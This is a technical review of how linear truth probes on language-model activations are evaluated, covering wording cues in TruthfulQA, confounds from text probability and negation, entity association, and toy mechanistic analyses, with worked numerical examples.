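Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules can often find the right answer in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. He looked at 256 questions, each with one right answer and several wrong ones. His first rule is to eliminate any answer that implies another. For example, if a song is about smoking weed, it is also about smoking marijuana, so neither answer can be the only right one. His second rule is to pick the odd one out.

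Together, the rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without the question, compared with 22.4% for random guessing, though Turner notes that 79.6% may be a slight overestimate. His implementation, which had a Gemini model apply the rules, reached 66.6%.

Both rules compare answers with one another, so a probe that scores one statement at a time cannot use them. The rules also rely on paraphrased answers, which can inflate a probe's test score. If a random split puts one version of a false answer in the training set and another in the test set, the probe can score well because it was trained on the same claim. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same set prevents this.

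*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) gives each TruthfulQA question one right and one wrong answer instead of a long list of options. Evans and colleagues chose the wrong answers by hand to express the intended misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on this version, which they take as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing also scores higher, at 50%, when there are only two options.

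The new version removes the odd-one-out problem, but the wording still gives away many answers. Namjoo and colleagues tested this on its 790 pairs with a logistic regression that used only six features of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

The classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715 on pairs held out from training. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A rule that labels answers true if they open with a negation and false otherwise would therefore be right (25 + 94)/2 = 59.5% of the time. The imbalance arises because the right response to a misconception is often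 "No".

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the answers without the question, and it scored 83%. Unlike the six-feature classifier, Qwen3-4B has learned many facts about the world, so its score may not be due entirely to the wording of the answers.

Cues can be much stronger when a model writes only the false half of a dataset. In HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The same six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973.

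### Removing the cues

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the wording cues in TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that contributed most to them. They gave each pair the score

b = Σ |β_f| · |d_f|

where d_f is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and β_f is the weight that the six-feature classifier gives that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole.

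Suppose the classifier gives negation a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2, and that true answers usually contain more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negation but 1 standard deviation shorter. The pair's score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length adds nothing because the true answer is shorter, contrary to the usual pattern.

Their method removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then puts back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUROC over the limit. This kept 476 of the 790 pairs. On those 476, the six-feature classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. The cleaned set may still contain other cues, since the method checks only these six features.

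Namjoo and colleagues then measured how the cues affect classifiers very similar to truth probes. They trained logistic regressions on the internal representations of nine models, using either the full TruthfulQA pairs or the cleaned ones. For testing, they had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer, more hedged, and opened with a negation. Another 131 pairs were ordinary factual answers written without regard to the cues. The table shows how often the classifiers were right for five of the nine models, and for the six features alone.

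| Input to the classifier | Reversed cues, full training set | Reversed cues, cleaned training set | Ordinary answers, full training set | Ordinary answers, cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
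| Six wording features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

The Llama probe trained on the full set chose the wrong answer in almost three quarters of the pairs with reversed cues, so it had evidently learned to rely on the wording. Cleaning the training data raised its score by 18 points. The smaller size of the cleaned set does not explain this gain, since probes trained on random sets of 476 pairs averaged 24.2%. Cleaning produced a statistically significant improvement for five of the nine models.

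Even after cleaning, the Llama probe did no better than guessing on the reversed pairs. On ordinary answers, none of the probes clearly beat the six wording features, given a sampling margin of about eight percentage points with 131 pairs. The probes therefore seem to have learned little about truth in general from TruthfulQA. The models in the table have under 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

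### False but probable

Popular misconceptions are useful mainly because they are false but probable as text. Lin and colleagues call such statements imitative falsehoods, because a model learns them by imitating what people write. Most edited statements, such as those in CounterFact, are false and improbable.

When Lin and colleagues scored models by the probabilities each assigned to TruthfulQA's reference answers, no model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models generally did worse. A probe that detected only text to which a model assigns low probability would presumably do badly on these answers too.

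The models' low scores do not seem to be caused by strange phrasing. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in TruthfulQA questions to make ordinary trivia or common-sense questions of the same form. Larger models answered these altered questions more truthfully, as they do on most tests.

However, these results come from models of 2021 and earlier. Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that the most capable models now often get the highest scores on TruthfulQA. Larger models also seem to do better even before developers train them to be helpful and truthful. Many of the old misconceptions may therefore no longer be more probable than the true answers. A researcher who wants false but probable statements for a current model should recompute the probabilities with that model and keep only the pairs in which the false answer is at least as probable as the true one.

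### When the model shares the misconception

If a model's training text often repeats a false claim, the model may come to represent it as true. A probe that then classifies the claim as true is wrong according to the dataset's labels, but it may be correctly detecting that the model represents the claim in the same way as other claims the model treats as true.

Suppose a test set has 100 misconceptions, each paired with its correction, and the model represents 30 of the misconceptions as true. A probe that perfectly detected what the model represents as true would get both statements right in 70 pairs and both wrong in the other 30, for an accuracy of 70%. The model's errors would account for the entire shortfall. A probe that detected only how popular a claim is would get nearly every statement wrong.

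Simple facts about cities cannot separate a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks common belief, because the true statements are also the ones people believe. Marks and Tegmark list as a limitation that they cannot distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed". Misconceptions can help, but only if the researcher has independent evidence of what the model believes.

Asking the model about each misconception in several different wordings can provide this evidence. If the model consistently rejects the claim about camels but the probe still classifies it as true, the probe is probably tracking how popular the claim is. If the model consistently accepts the claim, a good probe of belief should classify it as true. That result is desirable when the goal is to catch a model lying, but it is an error when the goal is to check facts. The model's answers are not conclusive,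 though, since they can differ from what its activations encode.

A further problem with training a probe on shared misconceptions is that it can learn popularity more than belief. Suppose the model represents belief and popularity as orthogonal features, with believed and disbelieved claims differing by 1 on the first, and popular and unpopular claims differing by 1 on the second. For 30% of the misconceptions, the model believes the misconception and rejects its correction, and for the rest it does the reverse. From the false class to the true class, average belief then rises by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while popularity falls by 1 because the false claim is always the popular one. A difference-in-means probe would therefore have the direction (0.4, −1).

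On ordinary facts that the model knows, such as Lyon being in France, the gaps in belief and popularity are both 1. The probe's score gap is then 0.4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −0.6, so it would score false statements higher than true ones on average. Adding an equal number of ordinary facts to the training data changes the direction to (0.7, 0), so the probe uses only belief.

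## Testing whether a probe has learned surprise

A wrong object usually makes a sentence improbable as well as false, so a probe that detects only improbable text can score well on an ordinary test set.

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the two properties go together in four of their datasets. They computed the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to it. A correlation r can be converted into a rough accuracy for a rule that labels the more probable half of the statements true. If the two classes are equally large and their log probabilities follow normal distributions with the same spread, the class averages are

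d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations apart. The rule's accuracy is then Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives this estimate.

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability | Estimated accuracy of "more probable means true" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Spanish-English translations | 0.95 | over 99% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
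| Negated translations | −0.89 | 3% |

The real distributions may not be normal, so these accuracies are only approximate. Even so, a probe could score about 95% on the cities by detecting only probability.

### Why "not" reverses the correlation

Adding "not" to a statement about which country a city is in reverses its truth, but the model still associates the city most strongly with the same country, so the false negated sentence tends to be more probable than the true one.

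The reversal can occur even when "not" makes "France" much less probable, because nearly 200 countries could truthfully complete "Lyon is not in" and the probability is split among them. Suppose a model gives "France" only 10% and divides the other 90% equally among 180 countries. Each of these gets 0.5%, so the false sentence about France is 20 times as probable as any one of the true sentences.

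Training text probably adds to the effect, since people rarely deny something that nobody would have thought.

### Probes trained on likely and unlikely text

To see how a probe that detects only probability would behave, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text without truth labels. They had the original Llama 13B generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens without a prompt. The last token was either the model's most probable choice, in which case they labeled the text "likely", or its 100th most probable, in which case they labeled it "unlikely".

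One likely text describes a market report on knitted sweaters and ends "demand outlook for". One unlikely text is a programmer's question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together". The labels depend only on the rank of the last token, so training a probe on them does not reward it for detecting truth.

These probes classified the Spanish-English translations accurately, as expected from the correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements are less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent information about truth beyond how plausible a text is.

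The control shows that the direction for likely text is not a general truth direction. It is weaker evidence about what truth probes detect, because it covers only one kind of surprise. The 100th most likely token often breaks the grammar or sense of a sentence, while "Lyon is in Vietnam" is grammatical but contradicts what the model has learned about Lyon. A model may represent these two kinds of surprise differently, so a truth probe could still rely on the second.

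A closer control would use ordinary sentences that the model cannot verify. "My neighbor keeps a cat" and "My neighbor keeps an otter" are both grammatical, and either could be true, but the second is less probable. If a probe trained on known facts scored the more probable sentence higher across many such pairs, it would be responding to something other than truth.

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reused the likely and unlikely texts with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two difference-in-means probes at layer 12, one on activations and the other on centroids, which describe how part of the network responds to small changes in its input. A centroid is the sum of the rows of the matrix that gives the effect of each input number on each output number.

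The centroid probes did better than the activation probes on Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. Walker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that centroids capture the action of producing a truthful statement. But the training labels record only which texts are likely, and a probe that detects probability better would also score higher wherever true statements are more probable than false ones. Their interpretation needs support from datasets where probability and truth conflict, such as the negated cities.

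### Shifting the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark tested whether adding a probe's direction to a model's activations changes whether the model labels statements true or false. They gave Llama 2 a prompt with two Spanish-English statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third statement for the model to label. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one.

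They scaled each direction so that, as measured by the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement in the probe's training data into the average true one. For the likely and unlikely texts, it would turn the average unlikely text into the average likely one. The size of the effect on false statements is

effect = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

where D is the average probability of answering TRUE minus that of answering FALSE. D⁺ is its value for true statements, D⁻ its value for false statements, and D* its value for false statements after the change. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for true statements swaps the roles of D⁺ and D⁻.

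The table gives the effects for difference-in-means directions.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
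| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

To see what 0.68 and 0.27 mean, suppose D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a difference of 1.4. Adding the direction for likely text raises D for false statements by 0.68 × 1.4 = 0.95, to 0.35, so on average the model now favors TRUE. Subtracting it from true statements lowers D by 0.27 × 1.4 = 0.38, to 0.42, so the model still favors TRUE on average.

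Marks and Tegmark call the direction for likely text a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than the truth directions. In the 70B model, it was clearly weaker at turning true answers into false ones, but slightly better than three of the four truth directions at turning false answers into true ones.

They suggest that the effect may come from the strong correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish-English statements, the only ones they used in this experiment. This is at best a partial explanation, since it doesn't account for how a direction that classifies truth poorly can change the model's answers so much. They list this as an open question.

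Vector length may partly explain this, because it affects how far a vector moves an activation but not how the vector ranks statements. Adding a vector of length L at an angle φ to the truth direction moves an activation by L cos φ along that direction. If the vector is five times as long as the distance between the average true and false statements, and cos φ is 0.2, it moves a false statement the full distance (5 × 0.2 = 1). The same vector could still be a poor classifier, because it points mostly in directions unrelated to truth. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would test this explanation.

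Repeating the experiment on negated translations would also help. If adding the direction for likely text still moved the answers towards TRUE, the model would seem to be using probability as a cue for truth. If it moved them towards FALSE, the direction would more likely encode whether the two words match, since a matching pair makes a negated statement false.

### Making statements look less like training text

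In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, published in October 2025, Patrick Haller and colleagues raised the surprise of true and false statements alike and measured how well probes could still separate them. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements came from the True-False dataset, TruthfulQA and two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and OpenBookQA. They altered the statements in five ways:

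- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- negating the statement, which reverses its label
- changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda, a character in *Star Wars*
- translating the statement into French or Spanish by machine

They compared a linear probe, a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and P(True), which uses the model's answer when asked whether a statement is correct. They retrained both kinds of probe on each altered version of the data, more than 2,000 probes in total. A drop in AUROC therefore suggests that the altered statements' activations are harder to separate, rather than that a probe trained on the original data failed to transfer.

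For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, but AUROC fell as average perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues measured each decline by the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity. P(True) declined fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.43 for the neural network.

The other datasets gave similar results, but the models differed widely. On the True-False dataset, the neural network's slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. A probe that starts near chance has little room to decline, so Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, which started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

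Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slopes were at least as steep on the MMLU questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. Perplexity seems to be a reasonable measure of how familiar a text is. The training data for OLMo is public, so Haller and colleagues could count how often each six-token sequence from the statements appears in it. Statements whose sequences were more common tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and using these counts instead of perplexity led to the same conclusions.

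If a truth probe's AUROC falls when typing errors are added to statements, the model's representation of truth may depend on how closely a statement resembles its training text. But a probe that detected only surprise would show a similar decline. Suppose true statements have a log probability 5 units higher than false ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. Log probability alone then gives an AUROC of 0.96. If typing errors add random variation with a standard deviation of 6, the average difference is still 5, but the AUROC falls to 0.71 because the two classes overlap more.

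The results on negated statements also don't show whether the probes learned truth or surprise. Negation barely changed their AUROC, but they had been retrained on negated statements. A surprise detector could do equally well after retraining, since it would only have to learn that the improbable statements are now the true ones.

Translation lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so average perplexity cannot fully explain why the AUROC falls. A more direct test would measure the difference in log probability between true and false statements in each altered dataset. If the AUROC fell only where this difference became harder to detect, the probes might well be relying on surprise. If the AUROC stayed high where the difference had vanished, the probes would have to be using something else.

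### What three tests would show

An invented example shows how test sets can separate truth from surprise. Suppose a model represents the two as independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the training data, the averages for true and false statements differ by 1 on truth and by 2 on surprise. The table shows the accuracy of three probes, each with its threshold midway between the class averages. In the "matched" test set, true and false statements are equally probable. In the "reversed" set, false statements are more probable than true ones, by the same margin that true ones were more probable in training.

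| What the probe uses | Ordinary test set | Matched test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Truth and surprise, by difference in means | 87% | 59% | 25% |
| Surprise only | 84% | 50% | 16% |

The truth-only probe looks like the worst of the three on the ordinary test set, but it is the only one whose accuracy stays the same on every test set.

A dataset maker can match true and false statements on perplexity by computing each statement's log probability under the model being probed, sorting the statements into narrow bands, and keeping equal numbers of true and false statements in each band. If a probe beats chance on this set, differences in the probability of whole statements cannot be the reason. The probe could still be detecting another form of surprise, such as an improbable last word in an otherwise probable sentence.

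Even if true and false statements have the same average surprise, a non-linear probe may still have learned surprise. If the false statements were all either very probable or very improbable, with the true ones in between, the averages could match and a small neural network could still separate the classes using surprise alone.

Matching works poorly on a dataset whose classes barely overlap. Under the same normal approximation as before, a correlation of 0.85 would leave about 11% of the cities set, or roughly 160 statements. A correlation of 0.95 would leave less than one of the 354 Spanish-English statements. So the dataset maker usually has to choose new, more probable false answers rather than select from existing ones. When Servedio and colleagues did this, their old probe's accuracy barely fell on cities but dropped to near chance on animals.

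Selection can also distort the result because it keeps only true statements to which the model assigns unusually low probability. The model may not have learned these facts, and if so, a low score is weak evidence about the probe.

One test uses datasets in which false text is more probable than true text. A probe that relies mainly on surprise should score below chance on these sets, unless someone retrains it on similar statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the same principle for models that are following instructions. In that setting, a probe may learn the answer that the instructions call for instead of the truth, and testing on similar data cannot distinguish the two. The paper concludes that researchers need test cases for which the possible explanations predict different results.

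Truth probes have done well on this test. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on statements about cities and their negations, were 96% to 99% accurate on negated statements about translations, where labeling the more probable statements true would be right about 3% of the time. Bürger and colleagues found one direction with an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, including those on topics left out of training. They also found a second direction with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as one would expect if it tracked surprise.

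These results rule out the possibility that the successful probes detect only surprise. A score below chance is harder to interpret, because "not" also reverses the relation between truth and association, so even a probe that partly detects truth can score below chance. Popular misconceptions can provide false but probable statements without "not", but the model may represent some of them as true.

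Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only log probabilities shows whether activations add anything to the probabilities the model already outputs. The baseline can be a single number for each statement or a small classifier. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of methods for detecting false model output, includes a logistic classifier that uses only statistics of the token log probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and variance. A truth probe should beat such a classifier when both are trained and tested on the same statements.

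In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), a linear probe scored 0.90 at finding unsupported claims in long answers, while perplexity scored 0.46. On TriviaQA, the scores were 0.83 and 0.30. Both comparisons used model-generated text, where false claims are often quite probable, so they don't show that a probe would beat log probability by as much on templates filled with random wrong answers.

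Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to express such comparisons. It measures how much of the room above a simpler classifier the probe gains:

U = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's probes, with a baseline that used only the letter and word sequences in each statement. The baseline scored near chance within most datasets, but 0.97 to 0.99 on number comparisons. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-English translations, the baseline scored 0.49 and the published probes reached 0.97, so U was (0.97 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.94.

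This rules out simple wording cues but not surprise. Letter and word sequences contain almost no information about what a Spanish word means, so the baseline cannot detect that a wrong translation is improbable. To test for surprise, a researcher would use the log-probability classifier as the baseline instead.

For the mixed probe in the invented example, U would be less than 0.2 on the ordinary test set, because log probability alone scores 84%. On the original Spanish-English statements, log probability may be so close to perfect that even a perfect probe's accuracy would not show that it had learned more than surprise. The comparison is more informative on matched statements.

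A probe can beat log probability without having learned truth. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations distinguish categories such as improbable, impossible and inconceivable events better than their output probabilities do. A probe could therefore beat log probability on statements about flying zebras by detecting that the event is impossible, yet fail to detect a false statement about something that could easily have happened.

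Surprise cannot explain why a single direction works on both affirmative and negated statements, so the best truth probes have learned something more. But surprise can inflate a probe's score when true statements are more probable than false ones. In the invented example, it raises the score from 69% to 87%. A high score on affirmative statements with random wrong answers therefore probably overstates how well a probe detects truth.

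## Testing whether a probe has learned entity association

A probe could separate most true statements from false ones by detecting whether the model closely associates the names in a statement, regardless of the claim about them. Matching true and false statements on probability doesn't fully solve this, because a false statement can be probable for reasons unrelated to its subject, such as ending in a common word.

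How easily a probe can use this shortcut depends on how a model internally processes a wrong object. Ravfogel and colleagues worked this out for the one-layer model they trained on artificial facts.

### How a wrong object leaves a trace

Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its object, a second subject and its object. Both objects are correct in most texts and random in the rest. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so it can predict the last object better if it represents whether the first object was correct.

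Ravfogel and colleagues argue that the same skill is useful for real text because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support because the label normally means that the article says the event did not happen, which can be a true statement.

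The model memorises the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and a linear truth signal appears much later, after about 7,500. By then, according to their analysis, the model does two things with each pair. When it reads the subject, it retrieves the object it expects. When it reads the object, it retrieves the subject to which that object belongs. It then subtracts what it has read from what it has retrieved, which leaves the residual

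ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(s_y) + β₁u(o_x) − β₂u(y).

Here x is the subject in the text and y is the object, o_x is the correct object for x, and s_y is the correct subject for y. The vectors e represent tokens as inputs, and the vectors u represent them as predictions. All these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and the weights α and β are positive.

Take "Gold has atomic number 79" and set all four weights to 1. The expected object is 79, and 79 belongs to gold, so

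ζ = −e(gold) + e(gold) + u(79) − u(79) = 0.

If the text has 34 instead, which belongs to selenium, then

ζ = −e(gold) + e(selenium) + u(79) − u(34).

No terms cancel this time, so the residual is the sum of four perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its squared length is 4, compared with 0 for the true pair.

A linear probe can't use this difference directly, because it computes a weighted sum of the activations and a squared length is not such a sum. For example, in an object swap where gold and selenium exchange atomic numbers, the activations of the two false statements add up to the same vector as those of the two true ones. Any linear score then gives both pairs the same total, so no threshold can separate the true statements from the false ones.

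Normalization solves this. Like most language models, the toy model rescales its activations, in this case by dividing each one by its length. At the object, the activation before rescaling contains the object's own input vector, a vector that marks the position, and half of ζ, because the model averages over the two tokens it has read. If the other position terms cancel, the squared length is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3 for a false one. (The published proof leaves out the half and so gets a larger value for false pairs, but the conclusion is the same.)

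After the division, the position marker has size 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in a true statement and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in a false one. A linear probe can separate the classes using this one component, even though the marker does not represent truth. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer model, including the token vectors, linear classification again worked only after normalization.

They caution that real models probably don't work quite this way. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023, the truth signal emerged gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalization itself makes truth linearly readable. But Llama 3 8B did behave as if it used a truth signal. After two false statements about which language someone speaks, it assigned the correct answer in the next statement about a fifth of the probability it assigned after two true ones. Adding the difference between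 the mean activations for true and false statements to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again.

The toy model also draws its false objects at random, with every object equally likely. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that false claims in real text come from a much narrower range. In their model, every wrong object is equally wrong because all the vectors are at right angles. In a real model, the vectors for "France" and "Switzerland" are presumably similar, so "Switzerland" would probably leave a weaker mismatch after "Lyon is in" than "Vietnam" would.

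This is an inference from the formula, and they did not test it, but the effect is easy to calculate. If the wrong object and the subject it belongs to each have a cosine similarity of c with their correct counterparts, and all other vectors stay perpendicular, the squared length of ζ is 4(1 − c). At c = 0.5 it is 2, so the squared length at the object falls from 3 to 2.5 and the position marker rises from 0.58 to 0.63. The gap from a true statement shrinks from 0.13 to 0.07. Near misses could therefore be harder to detect even when they are no more probable than other false statements.

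### The stated relation or any close link

The artificial language has only one relation, so a subject's correct object is also the only one the model associates with it. In natural text, a person is linked to a birthplace, a home, a workplace and many other places. To detect truth, a model must compare the object in the text with the one that fits the stated relation, but it could instead check only whether the object is associated with the subject.

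The "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested would correspond to the second comparison. They thought it might appear before a representation of truth does, either in models of intermediate size or in the middle layers of a larger one. Their evidence comes from comparing statements about cities with the negated versions, since negation reverses a statement's truth but not the association.

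Suppose the true and false statements about cities differ by t on truth and by a on association, and the two features are perpendicular. The axis that separates them is (t, a). For the negated statements it is (t, −a), because the true ones now contain the mismatched pairs. The cosine of the angle between the two axes is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²).

The cosine between the axes is −1 if the activations contain only association, 1 if they contain only truth, and 0 if the two are equally strong.

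Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in Llama 2 13B. The axes for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers. This fits the mismatch mechanism well. A model may first represent that a city and country don't match, and only later combine this with the word "not" to represent whether the whole sentence is true.

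But surprise could also produce this rotation, since it too reverses when a sentence gains a "not", as the correlations between truth and text probability showed. The rotation therefore suggests that something other than truth dominates the early layers, but it doesn't identify what. Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern with number comparisons, where association seems an unlikely explanation. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in Llama 2 13B but in the same direction in the 70B model. The 13B model may simply have represented whether the first number was larger.

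### Training on statements and their negations

If association has opposite effects in affirmative and negated sentences, training on both should cancel those effects. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on cities and their negations did better on other datasets than probes trained on cities alone, but most of the gain was on negated Spanish translations. The probes may have improved mainly because their training data included the word "not", rather than because they learned to ignore association.

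The number comparisons give better evidence. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved the probes on other datasets, though neither kind contains "not" and both look very different from sentences about cities. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements that translate Spanish words. A probe cannot learn from number comparisons that "silla" goes with "chair", so it must be using a feature that the two tasks share. That feature could still be a general signal that a statement matches what the model predicts.

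A probe trained without negated statements can do very poorly on them. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the first-generation Llama 30B. The probes did well on ordinary statements from topics left out of training. The researchers then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested probes from three layers on each set. Five of the six scores were below chance.

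A probe could mistake many features for truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". The second feature cannot explain below-chance accuracy on negated statements, because a probe that detected it would label all of them false and be right about half the time. To do worse, a probe has to score false negations higher than true ones, as one that relied on association or surprise would.

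Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on all the ordinary statements and the negated company statements, then tested them on the negated scientific facts. Performance was still poor, and they concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

This second experiment was a weak test of whether negations help, though its conclusion may be right. The training data had only 550 negated statements against roughly 16,000 ordinary ones, about 3% of the total. If association raises the score gap by 2 in ordinary statements and lowers it by 2 in negated ones, the average effect in this mix is about 1.87. With equal numbers, as Marks and Tegmark used, it would be zero. The training data also included the original form of every scientific fact in the test, with the opposite label. A probe that had partly memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend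 to get its negation wrong.

Equal numbers of ordinary and negated sentences cancel association completely only if its effect is equally strong in both. If the gap is 2 in ordinary sentences and −1 in negated ones, the average is 0.5 instead of 0. A researcher can check this by testing the trained probe separately on each kind of sentence.

Joining two statements with "and" or "or" doesn't test for entity association in the way that "not" does, because it doesn't reverse the association. Bao and colleagues found that probes for Llama 3.1 8B transferred to both kinds of joined statement, with better results for "and" on three of their topics. However, a true sentence with "and" contains two matched pairs, while a false one contains at most one. A true sentence with "or" contains at least one matched pair, while a false one contains none. In both cases, a probe that only counted matched pairs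 would rank every true sentence above every false one.

### Wrong answers that the model links to the subject

Cheang and colleagues studied association in models' own errors. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them with their most probable answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and Mistral 3,354.

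A wrong answer counted as associated if blocking attention from the subject shifted the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

They then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 for testing. The table shows the average AUROC over five random splits.

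| What the classifier uses | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
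| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the result is true. If that holds for truth probes in general, they are likely to classify any falsehood built from closely linked names as true.

The high scores on unassociated errors support the idea that recall is easy to detect. But they are partly a result of how Cheang and colleagues selected these errors. They chose errors that depended weakly on the subject, so a classifier can separate them from correct answers by detecting that weak dependence. A classifier could also separate them by detecting obscure subjects. Among the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most popular. Page views alone gave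 an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors.

The scores on associated errors matter more here. The classifier scores 0.69, which is far from reliable but clearly above chance, unlike the scores for answer probability and popularity. So Llama's activations contain some information about which of these answers are wrong.

There are two reasons not to apply the conclusion directly to truth probes. The first is that the classifier in these experiments reads the last token of an unfinished sentence, before any answer appears. According to the mismatch mechanism, a model compares the object it predicts with the object in the statement, but here the statement has no object yet. The experiments therefore test whether activations reveal that an answer will be wrong, while a truth probe classifies a complete statement.

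The other is that the wrong answers are the model's own. If Llama completes the sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Chicago", it may represent this as true, and a probe that perfectly detected what the model represents as true should then accept it. Suppose the model represents all its correct answers and a share b of its associated errors as true. A perfect probe of this kind would rank the remaining errors below every correct answer and could only guess on the rest, for an AUROC of

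(1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2.

This equals 0.69 when b is 0.62. The result would therefore occur if the activations encoded the model's beliefs perfectly and the model believed about three fifths of its associated errors. It would also occur if the model believed none of them and its activations encoded truth only weakly.

Experiments that implant false beliefs could help separate these explanations. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false facts and then applied truth probes to statements about them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes tended to score the implanted falsehoods as true, as a probe of belief should. The effect was more moderate on chat transcripts, where the probes also gave these falsehoods high scores in the model before this training. *Believe It or Not* therefore cautions that the probes may work less well on the chat format. Training a model on a false fact also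 strengthens the link between the names in it, so association remains a possible explanation.

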